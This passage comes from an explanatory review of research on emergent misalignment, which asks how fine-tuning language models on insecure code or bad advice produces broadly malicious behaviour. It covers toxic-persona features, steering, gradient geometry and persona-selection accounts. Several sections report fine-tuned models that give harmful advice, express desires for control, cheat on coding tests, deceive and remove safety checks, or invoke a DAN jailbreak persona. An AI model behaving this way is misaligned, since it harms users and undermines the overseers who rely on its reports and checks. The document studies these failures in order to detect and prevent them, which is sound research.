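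Wang and colleagues' autoencoder has 2.1 million features, and 64 of them are active for any one token. They trained it on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using about 136 billion tokens of text. They applied it unchanged to the chat version of GPT-4o, before and after fine-tuning.

They trained the autoencoder only on the base model because they suspected that the representations behind broad generalisation form during pretraining. Such an autoencoder can describe changes only in terms of features the base model already had, so it would miss any feature that fine-tuning created. The finding that fine-tuning strengthens existing features is therefore partly a result of this choice.

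### Comparing two models

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset had 6,000 examples. For the advice, they wrote versions with obviously wrong, subtly wrong and correct answers. All the versions with wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and those with correct answers did not.

The comparison had four steps:

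1. Run both models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers, average each feature's strength over the text, and subtract the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's.
2. Rank the features by how much they increased, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep 1,000 candidates.
3. Steer the original model with each candidate. Keep the ten features that produce the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
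4. Read the texts on which each of the ten is most active, and describe what they have in common.

The steering test selected the features, so nobody had to decide in advance which ones sounded harmful. But both the prompts and the scoring were about misalignment, so the procedure would probably have missed any change in the political views or musical tastes the model expressed.

### The "toxic persona" feature

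The strongest of the ten was feature 10, numbered for its place in the ranking, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious people, for example in a transcript of wartime airmen joking about the houses they fired on and a news report about an award for the worst sexist remarks of the year. In chats, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions, especially by asking it to play a character.

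The news report does not endorse the remarks it quotes. Like the moral foundation directions, the feature can be active on text that condemns bad conduct as well as on the conduct itself. Steering shows the feature's effect on the model's own writing more clearly. When the team added the feature to the original GPT-4o, the model answered in the style of a comically evil character.

Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including sarcastic advice, satire and sarcasm in fiction. Some of the results may therefore have a less sinister explanation, which is that a model trained on absurdly bad advice partly learns to write like a satirist. The evidence fits this explanation fairly well, since models trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active "sarcasm in fiction" feature and gave more satirical or absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice.

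Training on bad code or advice strengthened the features, and subtracting them from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment on unrelated questions. This is some of the best evidence for the use claim, but it doesn't show that the misalignment depended on the features, because a large enough shift away from villainy might cancel misalignment with another cause.

Fine-tuning also weakened some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that weakened most after training on bad advice and found several related to helpful assistants. Strengthening these features through steering made the model more aligned. The model may therefore misbehave partly because it has moved away from its usual assistant character, not only because it has moved towards a bad one.

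Reinforcement learning provides separate evidence that training strengthens something the model already had. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, and it too became misaligned in many of the domains. Rewards are single numbers, one per answer, and carry much less information than thousands of written examples. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or to DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character from a well-known jailbreak.

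### Detecting misalignment

The change in feature 10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments. The team had selected the feature using many of the same models, so this is weaker evidence than the same result on new models would be.

A better test mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Feature 10 rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers on the test prompts. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. A developer could thus use the feature to detect a contaminated dataset before ordinary tests do. The developer would have to fine-tune a model on the dataset first, so this method can't predict the effects of training from the data alone.

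The feature's activation also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it was more likely than a comparison model to deceive and to remove safety checks. A measure developed for one kind of misalignment therefore also detected related behavior.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written data, including 6,000 vulnerable functions from real software projects, gave a different result. Once the team excluded models that had become too incoherent, misalignment was below 1%, and feature 10 was not very active. If this result holds, the feature can distinguish between two sets of insecure code with different effects. However, some of the models had trained for only 5 to 15 steps, which may have been too few for the feature to become more active. The educational dataset would be a harder test of whether the feature can make this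 distinction.

Wang and colleagues also found that misalignment was easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, only 0.1% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned, and 35 steps on good health advice reduced the figure to 0.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* gives a reason for caution about such results. Its models also seemed to recover almost immediately, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers equalised the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

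### Tracing features to web text

If these features come from pretraining, some kinds of web text should activate them strongly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for such text using four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

They first improved the comparison by measuring each misaligned model against a model fine-tuned on good answers in the same subject, rather than against the original model. Suppose a feature for medical vocabulary rises by 2 after training on either good or bad medical advice, while a feature for villains rises by 0.1 after the good advice and 0.9 after the bad. The medical feature changes more relative to the original model, but relative to the good-advice model it doesn't change at all, while the villain feature rises by 0.8.

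For each subject, the team ranked the features by this difference and took the top 200. Most tracked things like the structure of a conversation or particular words, with no obvious connection to alignment. The team read short descriptions of the features, many of them machine-written, and picked features whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, toxicity or sarcasm. They also picked features for refusal and empathy from those that had fallen. This left 25 to 39 candidates per model.

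Steering with about 20% of the candidate features made an aligned model misaligned. The strongest was a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad data.

Picking features because they sound harmful could just confirm what the researchers expected. The team partly addressed this by steering three of the models, each with 50 features picked at random from the same top-200 lists. The highest misalignment rate for a random feature averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. The comparison somewhat favours the chosen features, because the team tried extra steering strengths on promising ones, but the gap is large.

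A more informative control would be to steer with features that sound just as sinister but that fine-tuning did not strengthen. If these worked equally well, the steering results would show that villain features make a model villainous, which is unsurprising, and would reveal little about what fine-tuning had done. There is some reason to suspect they would work equally well, because the amount by which fine-tuning strengthened a feature did not correlate with the feature's effect in steering.

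To trace the features, Vetter and colleagues collected a million web documents, split equally among 24 topics. They ran each document through the models and ranked the documents by each feature's average strength. This identifies the kind of text that activates a feature, but not the fine-tuning examples responsible for the misalignment. The models' developers have not published their pretraining data, so nobody knows whether it included these documents.

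The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and writing about getting around restrictions. Many were blogs, opinion pieces or fan pages about fictional characters. The sarcasm features were active on documents that shared a mocking tone but covered many unrelated subjects.

The team then fine-tuned the models on these documents to test whether the training would strengthen the features and cause misalignment. For 21 of 23 features, training on the top 1,000 documents strengthened the feature. But the human-written text did not produce clear misalignment, even after the team cleaned it up and added matching questions. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

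The effect was stronger when the model was fine-tuned on new questions and answers that a language model wrote with the same documents as inspiration. Gemma 3 27B then gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, with incoherence just under 10%. When the questions and answers were inspired by random documents, the rate was 4.0%, so the subject matter contributed to the effect. The format or the machine-written style must also matter, but the experiment does not separate the two.

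The features are only partly useful for screening training data. They identify text with relevant content, but a high score does not mean that training on the text will misalign the model. For example, documents about villains can strengthen a villain feature without making the assistant behave like a villain.

### A shared direction

A simpler comparison is to check whether models fine-tuned on different data change in the same direction. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated this by computing the difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, adding the resulting vector made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models more aligned. Li and colleagues report that the cosine similarities between directions from different datasets were mostly above 0.8.

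Such a high cosine could be partly due to the shared starting model and similar text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, with a baseline of adapters with random weights. Nadaf removed the component common to all changes and obtained a similarity score of 0.90 for the three models and 0.11 for the random adapters. This difference rules out chance, but three models trained on *good* advice would have been a stricter baseline, since any training on advice may have effects in common.

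The similarity extends to the weights. Nadaf found a small set of weight directions in which the changes from fine-tuning were about a hundred times more concentrated than expected by chance. Blocking these directions during training reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.54 on a log-probability scale, compared with 0.15 when random directions were blocked. However, the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

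### Shared attention heads

Two models could produce similar activations through different computations. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared computations in attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on each of the same three kinds of bad advice.

In one study, researchers computed a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model from 50 pairs of good and bad answers. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activation at a later layer towards the misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads were among the five with the largest effect in all three models. Even one such head would have been very unlikely by chance.

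The heads also affected behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

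The answers did not become less coherent. However, the test had only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so a few unusual prompts could strongly influence the percentages. The 95% interval for the medical model's advantage over random heads is 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points.

Each replaced set included two heads not shared by all three models, so the table does not isolate the effect of the shared heads. Haseeb and Tahir tested the three shared heads separately by transplanting their outputs from one fine-tuned model to another. On average, a transplant restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' usual effect on the model's preference between fixed good and bad answers. This suggests that the heads function similarly in the three models, at least for that preference.

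The researchers computed all three misalignment directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which all came from the medical model. Using the same texts probably made the directions, and hence the lists of heads, more alike. The result also applies only to models fine-tuned from the same original model, since "head 4 in layer 21" has no counterpart in a different architecture.

### Why training finds the general solution

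A model could fit a dataset of bad medical advice by learning only to give bad medical advice. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues asked why this does not happen. They managed to train a narrowly misaligned model, but only by adding a penalty for changing its answers in other domains. The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

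The narrow solution therefore exists, and ordinary training passes it over. Soligo and colleagues compared it with the general solution in three ways:

- *Loss.* The general solution fits the training data better for a change of the same size.
- *Stability.* Small disturbances do less damage to the general solution's fit.
- *Influence in pretraining data.* Pushing the model along the general direction changes its predictions on ordinary text more than pushing it along the narrow one.

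To see why the first difference matters, suppose each unit of change along the general direction lowers the loss by 0.5, and each unit along the narrow direction lowers it by 0.3. Reducing the loss by 1.5 then takes three units of general change or five of narrow change. Training follows the steepest decrease in loss, so it will mostly move the model along the general direction unless a penalty raises the loss for moving that way.

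Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution without such a penalty by varying the learning schedule for one dataset. They found no run that stayed better aligned on other subjects while fitting the training data equally well. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues, although other settings might still succeed.

Nadaf found that along the persona directions in the weights, the loss rose with the square of the distance, as it does at an ordinary minimum, and its total curvature was about seven times that of random directions. Small changes in these directions therefore have large effects. This fits the finding about influence better than the idea Nadaf was testing, that the general direction is easy to learn because the loss is unusually flat along it and the model can drift without raising the loss.

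### Evidence for several directions

Soligo and colleagues, Nadaf, and Haseeb and Tahir all found convergence among models trained on bad advice, and the last two studies used advice on the same three subjects. Li and colleagues tested whether this convergence extends to models trained on insecure code, on the eccentric tastes that also cause some misalignment, and on versions of the advice and tastes rewritten as code.

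| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Medical advice / financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Medical advice / insecure code | −0.04 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Financial advice / insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice / eccentric tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice / medical advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice / eccentric tastes as code | −0.12 |

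The cosines are high for datasets that share a conversational format and much lower when one dataset is code, even when the content is the same. Across the models and datasets, the code versions also produced about half as much misalignment as the conversational ones.

An ablation test in OLMo also suggests that the bad-medical-advice and insecure-code models do not share one harmful direction. The model trained on bad medical advice had a misalignment rate of 4.5%. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%. If the two models shared one direction, both removals should have lowered the rate. The reported comparison does not include removing a random direction, so the increase could be a side effect of removing almost any large component.

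These results can be reconciled with Wang and colleagues' finding that the toxic persona feature rose after training on both code and advice, because a cosine compares everything that differs between two sets of answers. Suppose each direction has three components, the first for malice and the others for features of the format. The directions (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) contain the same amount of malice, but their cosine is only 0.1. A low cosine therefore rules out one dominant shared direction but not a smaller shared component. The two studies also used different models.

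Even within GPT-4o, misalignment took different forms. Wang and colleagues found that the model trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violations of privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a satire feature could produce factual errors.

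Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, studied this variety on a larger scale, applying a benchmark of eight kinds of misaligned behaviour to eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could show very different mixes of these behaviours. A single direction fitted to the overall rate would miss these differences.

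Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models instructed to act evil. The average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answer was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code, but only −0.08 in the instructed models. This is a good argument against the idea that fine-tuning switches a model completely to an evil persona, but fine-tuning could still make such a persona more active on some prompts than on others. The correlations in the instructed models also varied widely, from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another.

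Some spillover does not involve malice. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written by someone with a particular belief about themselves. The belief also affected the models' answers to kinds of questions the training had not covered. Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable were about three to six times as likely as models trained on the opposite belief to say "I don't know" to factual questions they had previously answered correctly.

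These models gave misaligned answers at most 0.1% of the time, compared with 8.9% to 17.4% for models trained to show emergent misalignment. A monitor that checked only for a toxic persona might well miss a change like this. Mapping spillover in general would require directions for beliefs and attitudes that nobody would label harmful.

### Looking for the direction before fine-tuning

This method requires a model that has already been fine-tuned, so it can find the association only after the training has done harm. It also helps to know in advance what the harm is. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew which behaviour they were looking for and had prompts that reliably produced it.

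They did show that the first step can work without those prompts. When they ranked features by their change on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, although someone would then have to recognise which of those 100 features mattered.

A researcher could test the presence claim by running the original model on the training data and checking whether feature 10 is more active on the insecure dataset than on the educational one or on ordinary buggy code.

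Nadaf came closer to this by extracting directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer didn't change, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this in four domains, including code, and kept four directions for each.

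The directions from different domains overlapped by 51% on average, compared with less than 0.1% for random directions. Random directions are a weak baseline, because similar descriptions of the speaker in every domain will produce similar differences. Writing-style directions, which Nadaf extracted the same way, overlapped by 80%. More usefully, only 18% of the shared persona directions lay within the shared style directions, so the two were largely separate.

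Adding the persona directions to the original model raised misalignment from 0% to as much as 45%, while adding a random vector had no effect. Nadaf also removed the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. This reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, whereas removing random directions left it at 27.5%. When Nadaf removed the persona directions only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third, so the directions seem to matter more for learning the behaviour than for producing it later.

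This is strong evidence that a direction found in advance can contribute to spillover, though it comes from only one model. But the model trained without these directions also failed to learn to give the bad advice it was trained on, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.90 to 0. The directions may therefore be necessary for giving reckless advice on any subject, in which case removing them kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour that would otherwise have spread.

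## Two accounts of how an association could spread a trained behaviour

Nadaf's results suggest that persona directions contribute to spillover, but they do not explain how training on one kind of text moves a model along those directions on other kinds. There are two main accounts. In the geometric account, the movement follows from the arithmetic of weight updates, because an update that fits the model to one input also changes its output for every input that it represents similarly. In the inferential account, the training data are evidence about the speaker's character, and the model then writes as the character that best fits this evidence.

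### One training step in a linear layer

A linear layer multiplies an input vector f by a weight matrix W to give the output Wf. Suppose a model trains on one example with input fₜ. Let g be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the output, which points in the direction that would lower the loss fastest. Training can move the output only by changing W. With a learning rate of η, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

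ΔW = η g fₜᵀ

For a different input fₑ, such as a question about ruling the world, the output changes by

ΔW fₑ = η(fₜ · fₑ)g

If v is a value direction of length 1, the output's position along v changes by

η(fₜ · fₑ)(g · v)

Spillover therefore requires the new input to overlap with the training input, and the push on the output to point partly along the value direction. If either overlap is zero, the new output doesn't move along v. With η = 0.1, an input overlap of 0.4 and an output overlap of 0.5, one step moves the new output 0.02 along v. If the input overlap is 0.05 instead, the movement is only 0.0025.

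Over a whole dataset, these small movements add up if most are in the same direction along v, and they cancel out if they are in opposite directions.

The formula can also accommodate the educational control, because g depends on the request as well as the answer. At the model's final output, g is the difference between the actual next token and the probabilities the model gave to each token. If the user has asked for vulnerable code, the model already gives that code a higher probability, so g is smaller.

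### From one layer to a whole model

An activation in a deep network depends on the weights of every earlier layer. Let J be the matrix that records how a small change in each weight affects the activation. To a first approximation, one training step changes the activation for a new input by

Δhₑ ≈ η Jₑ Jₜᵀ g

where g is now the negative gradient with respect to the training example's activation. In a single linear layer, JₑJₜᵀ only multiplies g by the number fₜ · fₑ. In a deep network, it can also turn g in another direction. Suppose g is (1, 0), v is (0, 1), and JₑJₜᵀ has the rows (0.4, 0) and (0.2, 0.4). The product with g is (0.4, 0.2), so a step with η = 0.1 moves the activation 0.02 along v even though g and v are perpendicular.

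Real texts have many tokens, and the gradient at each one contributes to the change at all the others. Each training step also alters the activations and gradients, so overlaps measured at the start gradually go out of date. In LoRA, the matrix B in the correction BA starts at zero, so the first step changes only B, and the relevant input overlap is Afₜ · Afₑ. The thin matrix A compresses the inputs, which may change how similar they are.

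The cosine between activations is therefore only a proxy. The first-order effect is determined by the dot product, over all the weights, of the gradient of the training loss and the gradient of the behaviour of interest on the new prompt. For one weight matrix and one token in each text, this dot product is the overlap between the input activations multiplied by the overlap between the gradients at the matrix's output. Comparing activations measures only the first factor, usually at a single layer. Two prompts could have very similar activations but need opposite changes to make their answers more malicious.

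The cosine between a code direction and a malice direction is also a proxy for g · v. The code direction captures how the model's activations differ when it reads insecure and secure code, and this difference may not match the push that training applies.

### Gradients along a persona vector

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured this push more directly in *Shifting the Gradient*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers to ordinary questions, such as advice to use gaslighting to make someone more open-minded. Before training, they computed the cosine between the negative activation gradient and the model's evil persona vector at layer 20. They found a small but consistent push towards evil, with an average cosine of 0.0122, compared with almost zero for a random direction.

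They then tested whether this push affects the model's answers. During one pass through the data, they altered the gradient's component along the evil vector at every layer. A judge model then scored how evil the resulting answers were, from 0 to 100.

| Gradient along the evil vector | Trained on evil data | Trained on normal data |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Forced towards evil | 96.1 | 97.7 |
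| Forced away from evil | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 0.0 |

The same changes along a random direction had almost no effect on the model trained on evil data. Training can thus instil or prevent malice by pushing along the evil vector. But the model learned to be evil almost as well without this push, which is a problem for any forecast based on g · v alone. Other directions may carry the trait, and the matrix JₑJₜᵀ can turn a perpendicular gradient towards the evil vector. Forcing the gradient towards the evil vector also lowered the model's coherence score from 89.4 to 31.0 on the evil data.

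The sign of the gradient did not reliably predict the effect of training either. In Qwen3-4B, the gradient initially pointed away from the hallucination vector, yet training on hallucinated answers raised the hallucination score to 99.2. Insecure code, unlike these datasets, does not openly display the trait, so its association with malice could be much weaker.

Gradients were better at predicting how adding one trait's vector affects the learning of another trait. In preventative steering, researchers add a trait vector to the activations during training and remove it afterwards. The added vector produces more of the trait than the training data show, so training shifts the model away from the trait. Grant and colleagues found that, before any fine-tuning, adding the evil vector turned the gradient away from both evil and sycophancy, while adding the sycophancy vector turned it away only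 from sycophancy.

The training results matched. The evil vector reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2 in a model trained on sycophantic data, but the sycophancy vector reduced evil only from 91.7 to 81.4. Cosine similarity between the two trait vectors could not have predicted this asymmetry. However, this is only one pair of traits, and the experiment tested preventing a trait that was in the data, not predicting one that was absent from it.

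### Drift towards directions that matter for safety

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that overlap at the start of training can be misleadingly low. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens safety, even though, in a space of billions of weights, an update for an unrelated task should be almost perpendicular to the few directions on which safe behaviour depends.

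Their explanation involves the curvature of the loss. Let u be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss with respect to the weights at the start and H the matrix of its second derivatives. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−tu + ½t²Hu

Even if u has no component along the safety directions, Hu may have one. For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both starting at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −x − cxy, and the harm to safety is ½λy². At first, only changing x lowers the loss. Once x has grown, increasing y lowers it too, so y grows to about ½ct² and the harm to about λc²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the harm by 16. If training had changed y from the start, the harm would have grown with t², and doubling the time would have multiplied it by only four.

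Springer and colleagues prove that the fourth-power growth is a lower bound early in training if safety depends on a few sharply curved directions, the initial update nearly avoids them, and the curvature bends the path towards them. They found evidence in real models that safety depends on a few such directions, but measuring the bending required too much computation. The theorem therefore explains how harmless data could damage safety, but it doesn't establish that this usually happens.

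They also tested an overlap score, ΔwᵀFΔw. Here Δw is the change in weights and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much each change in the weights alters the model's probabilities for safe answers. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, then had a judge rate their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | LLaMA-3.2-3B, all weights | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA |
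|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| General instructions, random | 2.92 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| General instructions, chosen by gradient | 3.68 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When training updated every weight, the overlap score was clearly higher for the bad advice and the openly harmful answers than for the ordinary datasets. Under LoRA, which most studies of emergent misalignment on open models use, the score had no clear relationship with harm. It also failed to flag the instructions that earlier researchers had picked out of a harmless dataset by comparing gradients. In LLaMA with all weights updated, these instructions did far more damage than random ones, so the simple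 gradient comparison found damaging instructions that the more elaborate score missed.

Springer and colleagues describe the score as predictive, but it requires the weight changes from a finished fine-tuning run. It can therefore forecast the result of a safety test but not the result of training. The score is also the same for a weight change and its exact opposite, so it measures how much the change disturbs the safe answers but not which values replace them.

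### Training data as evidence about a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the inferential account. To predict text by many different people, a model has to learn what those people are like. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose answers users see. They predict that training on a prompt x and answer y will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x.

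On this view, training on insecure code leads to malicious behaviour because people who secretly insert vulnerabilities are more likely to be malicious. The same reasoning covers spillover unrelated to morality. After training on archaic bird names, a model gave the number of US states as 38, as though the speaker lived in the nineteenth century.

Suppose the model initially gives a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious, or odds of 1 to 99, and that a malicious character is five times as likely as a decent one to give the insecure answer. By Bayes' rule, each independent example multiplies the odds by 5, so three examples bring them to 125 to 99, a probability of about 56%. If the user wants vulnerable code for a class, both characters are equally likely to supply it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1% however many examples there are.

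Taken literally, this calculation greatly overpredicts misalignment. Ten such examples would raise the probability of malice above 99.99%, but after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-4o had a misalignment rate of only about 20% on the main questions. One reason may be that the examples are not independent, since a single habit could account for all of them. Another may be that other characters also fit the data. Suppose there is a 10% prior probability that the Assistant is merely careless, and that a careless character is as likely as a malicious one to write insecure code. Three examples then raise the probability of malice to only 8.5%, and more examples could never raise it above 9.1%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which characters the model distinguishes.

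Marks and colleagues think that equating fine-tuning with this kind of updating is somewhat too strong. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a *user's* message about a coin flip that would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one. When heads led to the preferred task, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas the pretrained model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Learning about the Assistant's character should not change predictions about a user's coin. The geometric account explains this result more naturally, because the same weights produce the text of both speakers.

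### How gradient descent could make the inference

The two accounts may describe the same process. Imagine a model that mixes the predictions of a malicious and a decent character, with a probability π of malice, and suppose that training can change only π. One step of gradient descent changes the log-odds of malice by

η × (π after applying Bayes' rule − π before)

With a prior of 1% and a likelihood ratio of 5, Bayes' rule would raise π to 4.8%, an increase of 1.61 in the log-odds. If η is 0.1, the gradient step raises the log-odds by only 0.0038, so gradient descent moves in the same direction as Bayes' rule but much more slowly. When the likelihood ratio is 1, the gradient is zero and π does not change.

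In this simple model, the likelihood ratio determines the push along the malice direction. A real model can also change in ways unrelated to character, and whether those changes matter is an empirical question.

### Different measurements and predictions

Researchers would need to measure gradient overlaps between the training examples and test prompts under the geometric account, and likelihood ratios under the inferential account. They could estimate the likelihood ratios by telling the original model that the speaker is either malicious or decent, and comparing the probabilities it assigns to each training answer in the two cases.

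Grant and colleagues' results come close to such an estimate. On the evil data, the average loss per token was 3.36 after prompts that instructed the model to be evil and 3.83 after neutral ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 per token, which would compound to roughly 10²⁰ over a 100-token answer. So again the raw ratios cannot be treated as literal updates, but they could still be used to rank datasets. A useful test would be whether the ratio is higher for the insecure data than for the educational data.

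Without a measurement of this kind, persona accounts may describe spillover without explaining it. Zhang and colleagues object that the persona framework may be more correlational than mechanistic, since a shift towards a toxic persona could simply mean that bad tokens have become more probable. Researchers can also easily find a persona that fits after seeing the results. A fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos might suggest a contrarian, a joker or a harmless eccentric, and we would expect misalignment from only some of these.

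The accounts make different predictions when the data's form changes but its content doesn't. Bad medical advice implies much the same character in conversation as inside a Python function, but it produces very different activations. Li and colleagues' results favour the geometric account, since the code versions caused less misalignment and test prompts closer to the training data elicited more of it. Defenders of the inferential account could reply that the model learns who is speaking in a particular kind of conversation, but they would then need to specify in advance which conversations count as similar.

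Other results that seem to support the inferential account do not clearly distinguish it from the other account. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared training on incorrect advice with training on an openly evil character's answers to the same kinds of question. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the evil answers caused much more misalignment than the incorrect advice, which caused almost none. The evil answers also left general knowledge nearly intact, so the misalignment was not a result of lost ability. But either account would predict the difference in misalignment, because evil answers both provide better evidence of an evil speaker and push the model harder along an evil direction.

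A model that has only selected a darker character should still be able to play other characters as well as before. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested this by asking models to answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 people, such as a Himalayan tour guide. The share of GPT-4o's answers at the extremes of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. Training on insecure code also made the same character's repeated answers less consistent. Most of this inconsistency appeared after training on secure code too, so it was largely a general effect of fine-tuning.

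The insecure-code models did not resemble a toxic character when answering as themselves, either. They still rated care and fairness highly, whereas the original models rated both low when told to play toxic characters. Costa and Vicente conclude that fine-tuning partly breaks down the model's ability to keep characters apart, possibly alongside a shift in the Assistant's own character. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence about how a model behaves, but these results count against the simplest version of persona selection, in which training only replaces one intact character with another.

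### Loss of safety training

A third possibility is that narrow training erases some of the model's earlier safety training. This is called catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task overwrites what a network learned before. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) describes emergent misalignment as an instance of it. If a chat model behaves well only because post-training suppresses bad behaviour learned from web text, removing the suppression could look as if the model had gained a new persona. Steering and feature comparisons may not be enough to tell forgetting from a new persona, since Vetter and colleagues found that misalignment training both strengthened villainous features and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity.

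Secure-code controls give a rough idea of how much forgetting comes from fine-tuning on code in general. Costa and Vicente report these alignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

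Training on secure code did not damage the GPT models. The fall after secure code was about a third as large as the fall after insecure code in Qwen3, and about 15% as large in Qwen3.5. Some of the fall in Qwen3 may reflect confused answers rather than bad values, because secure code also reduced its coherence score from 98.8 to 45.6. The control does not rule out forgetting specific to the insecure data, because writing insecure code directly contradicts some of what safety training teaches and so may erase more of that training.

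If forgetting were the main cause, a misaligned model should behave like the pretrained model it came from. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on individual questions and found average correlations of about 0.3 in their larger question sets, so the pretrained model's scores explain only about 9% of the variation in the misaligned model's scores. Even this may overstate the resemblance, because some questions get harmful answers from almost any model. Scores from an unrelated pretrained model would provide a baseline.

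Wang and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in models that had never had safety training, which is the clearest evidence against forgetting as a complete explanation.

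## Predicting how training on one value changes others

Liu and colleagues trained models to follow one value at a time and measured how this changed the models' adherence to dozens of others. Across thousands of pairs of values, they tested whether the similarity between two values' representations could predict the change. This is the most direct test of the association hypothesis so far, although it covers associations between values, not between a value and a task such as coding.

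### The values and the training runs

The values come from Anthropic's constitution, a published document describing how its Claude models should behave. Liu and colleagues started with 211 behaviours that other researchers had extracted from it. They used a language model to discard behaviours that were too vague, could not be seen in a single exchange, or had opposites that a model would refuse to demonstrate. They then removed near-duplicates and a few others by hand, which left 66 values. These values include giving honest feedback on creative work, fixing only the code problem the user asked about, and refusing to help anyone get around constitutional limits on power.

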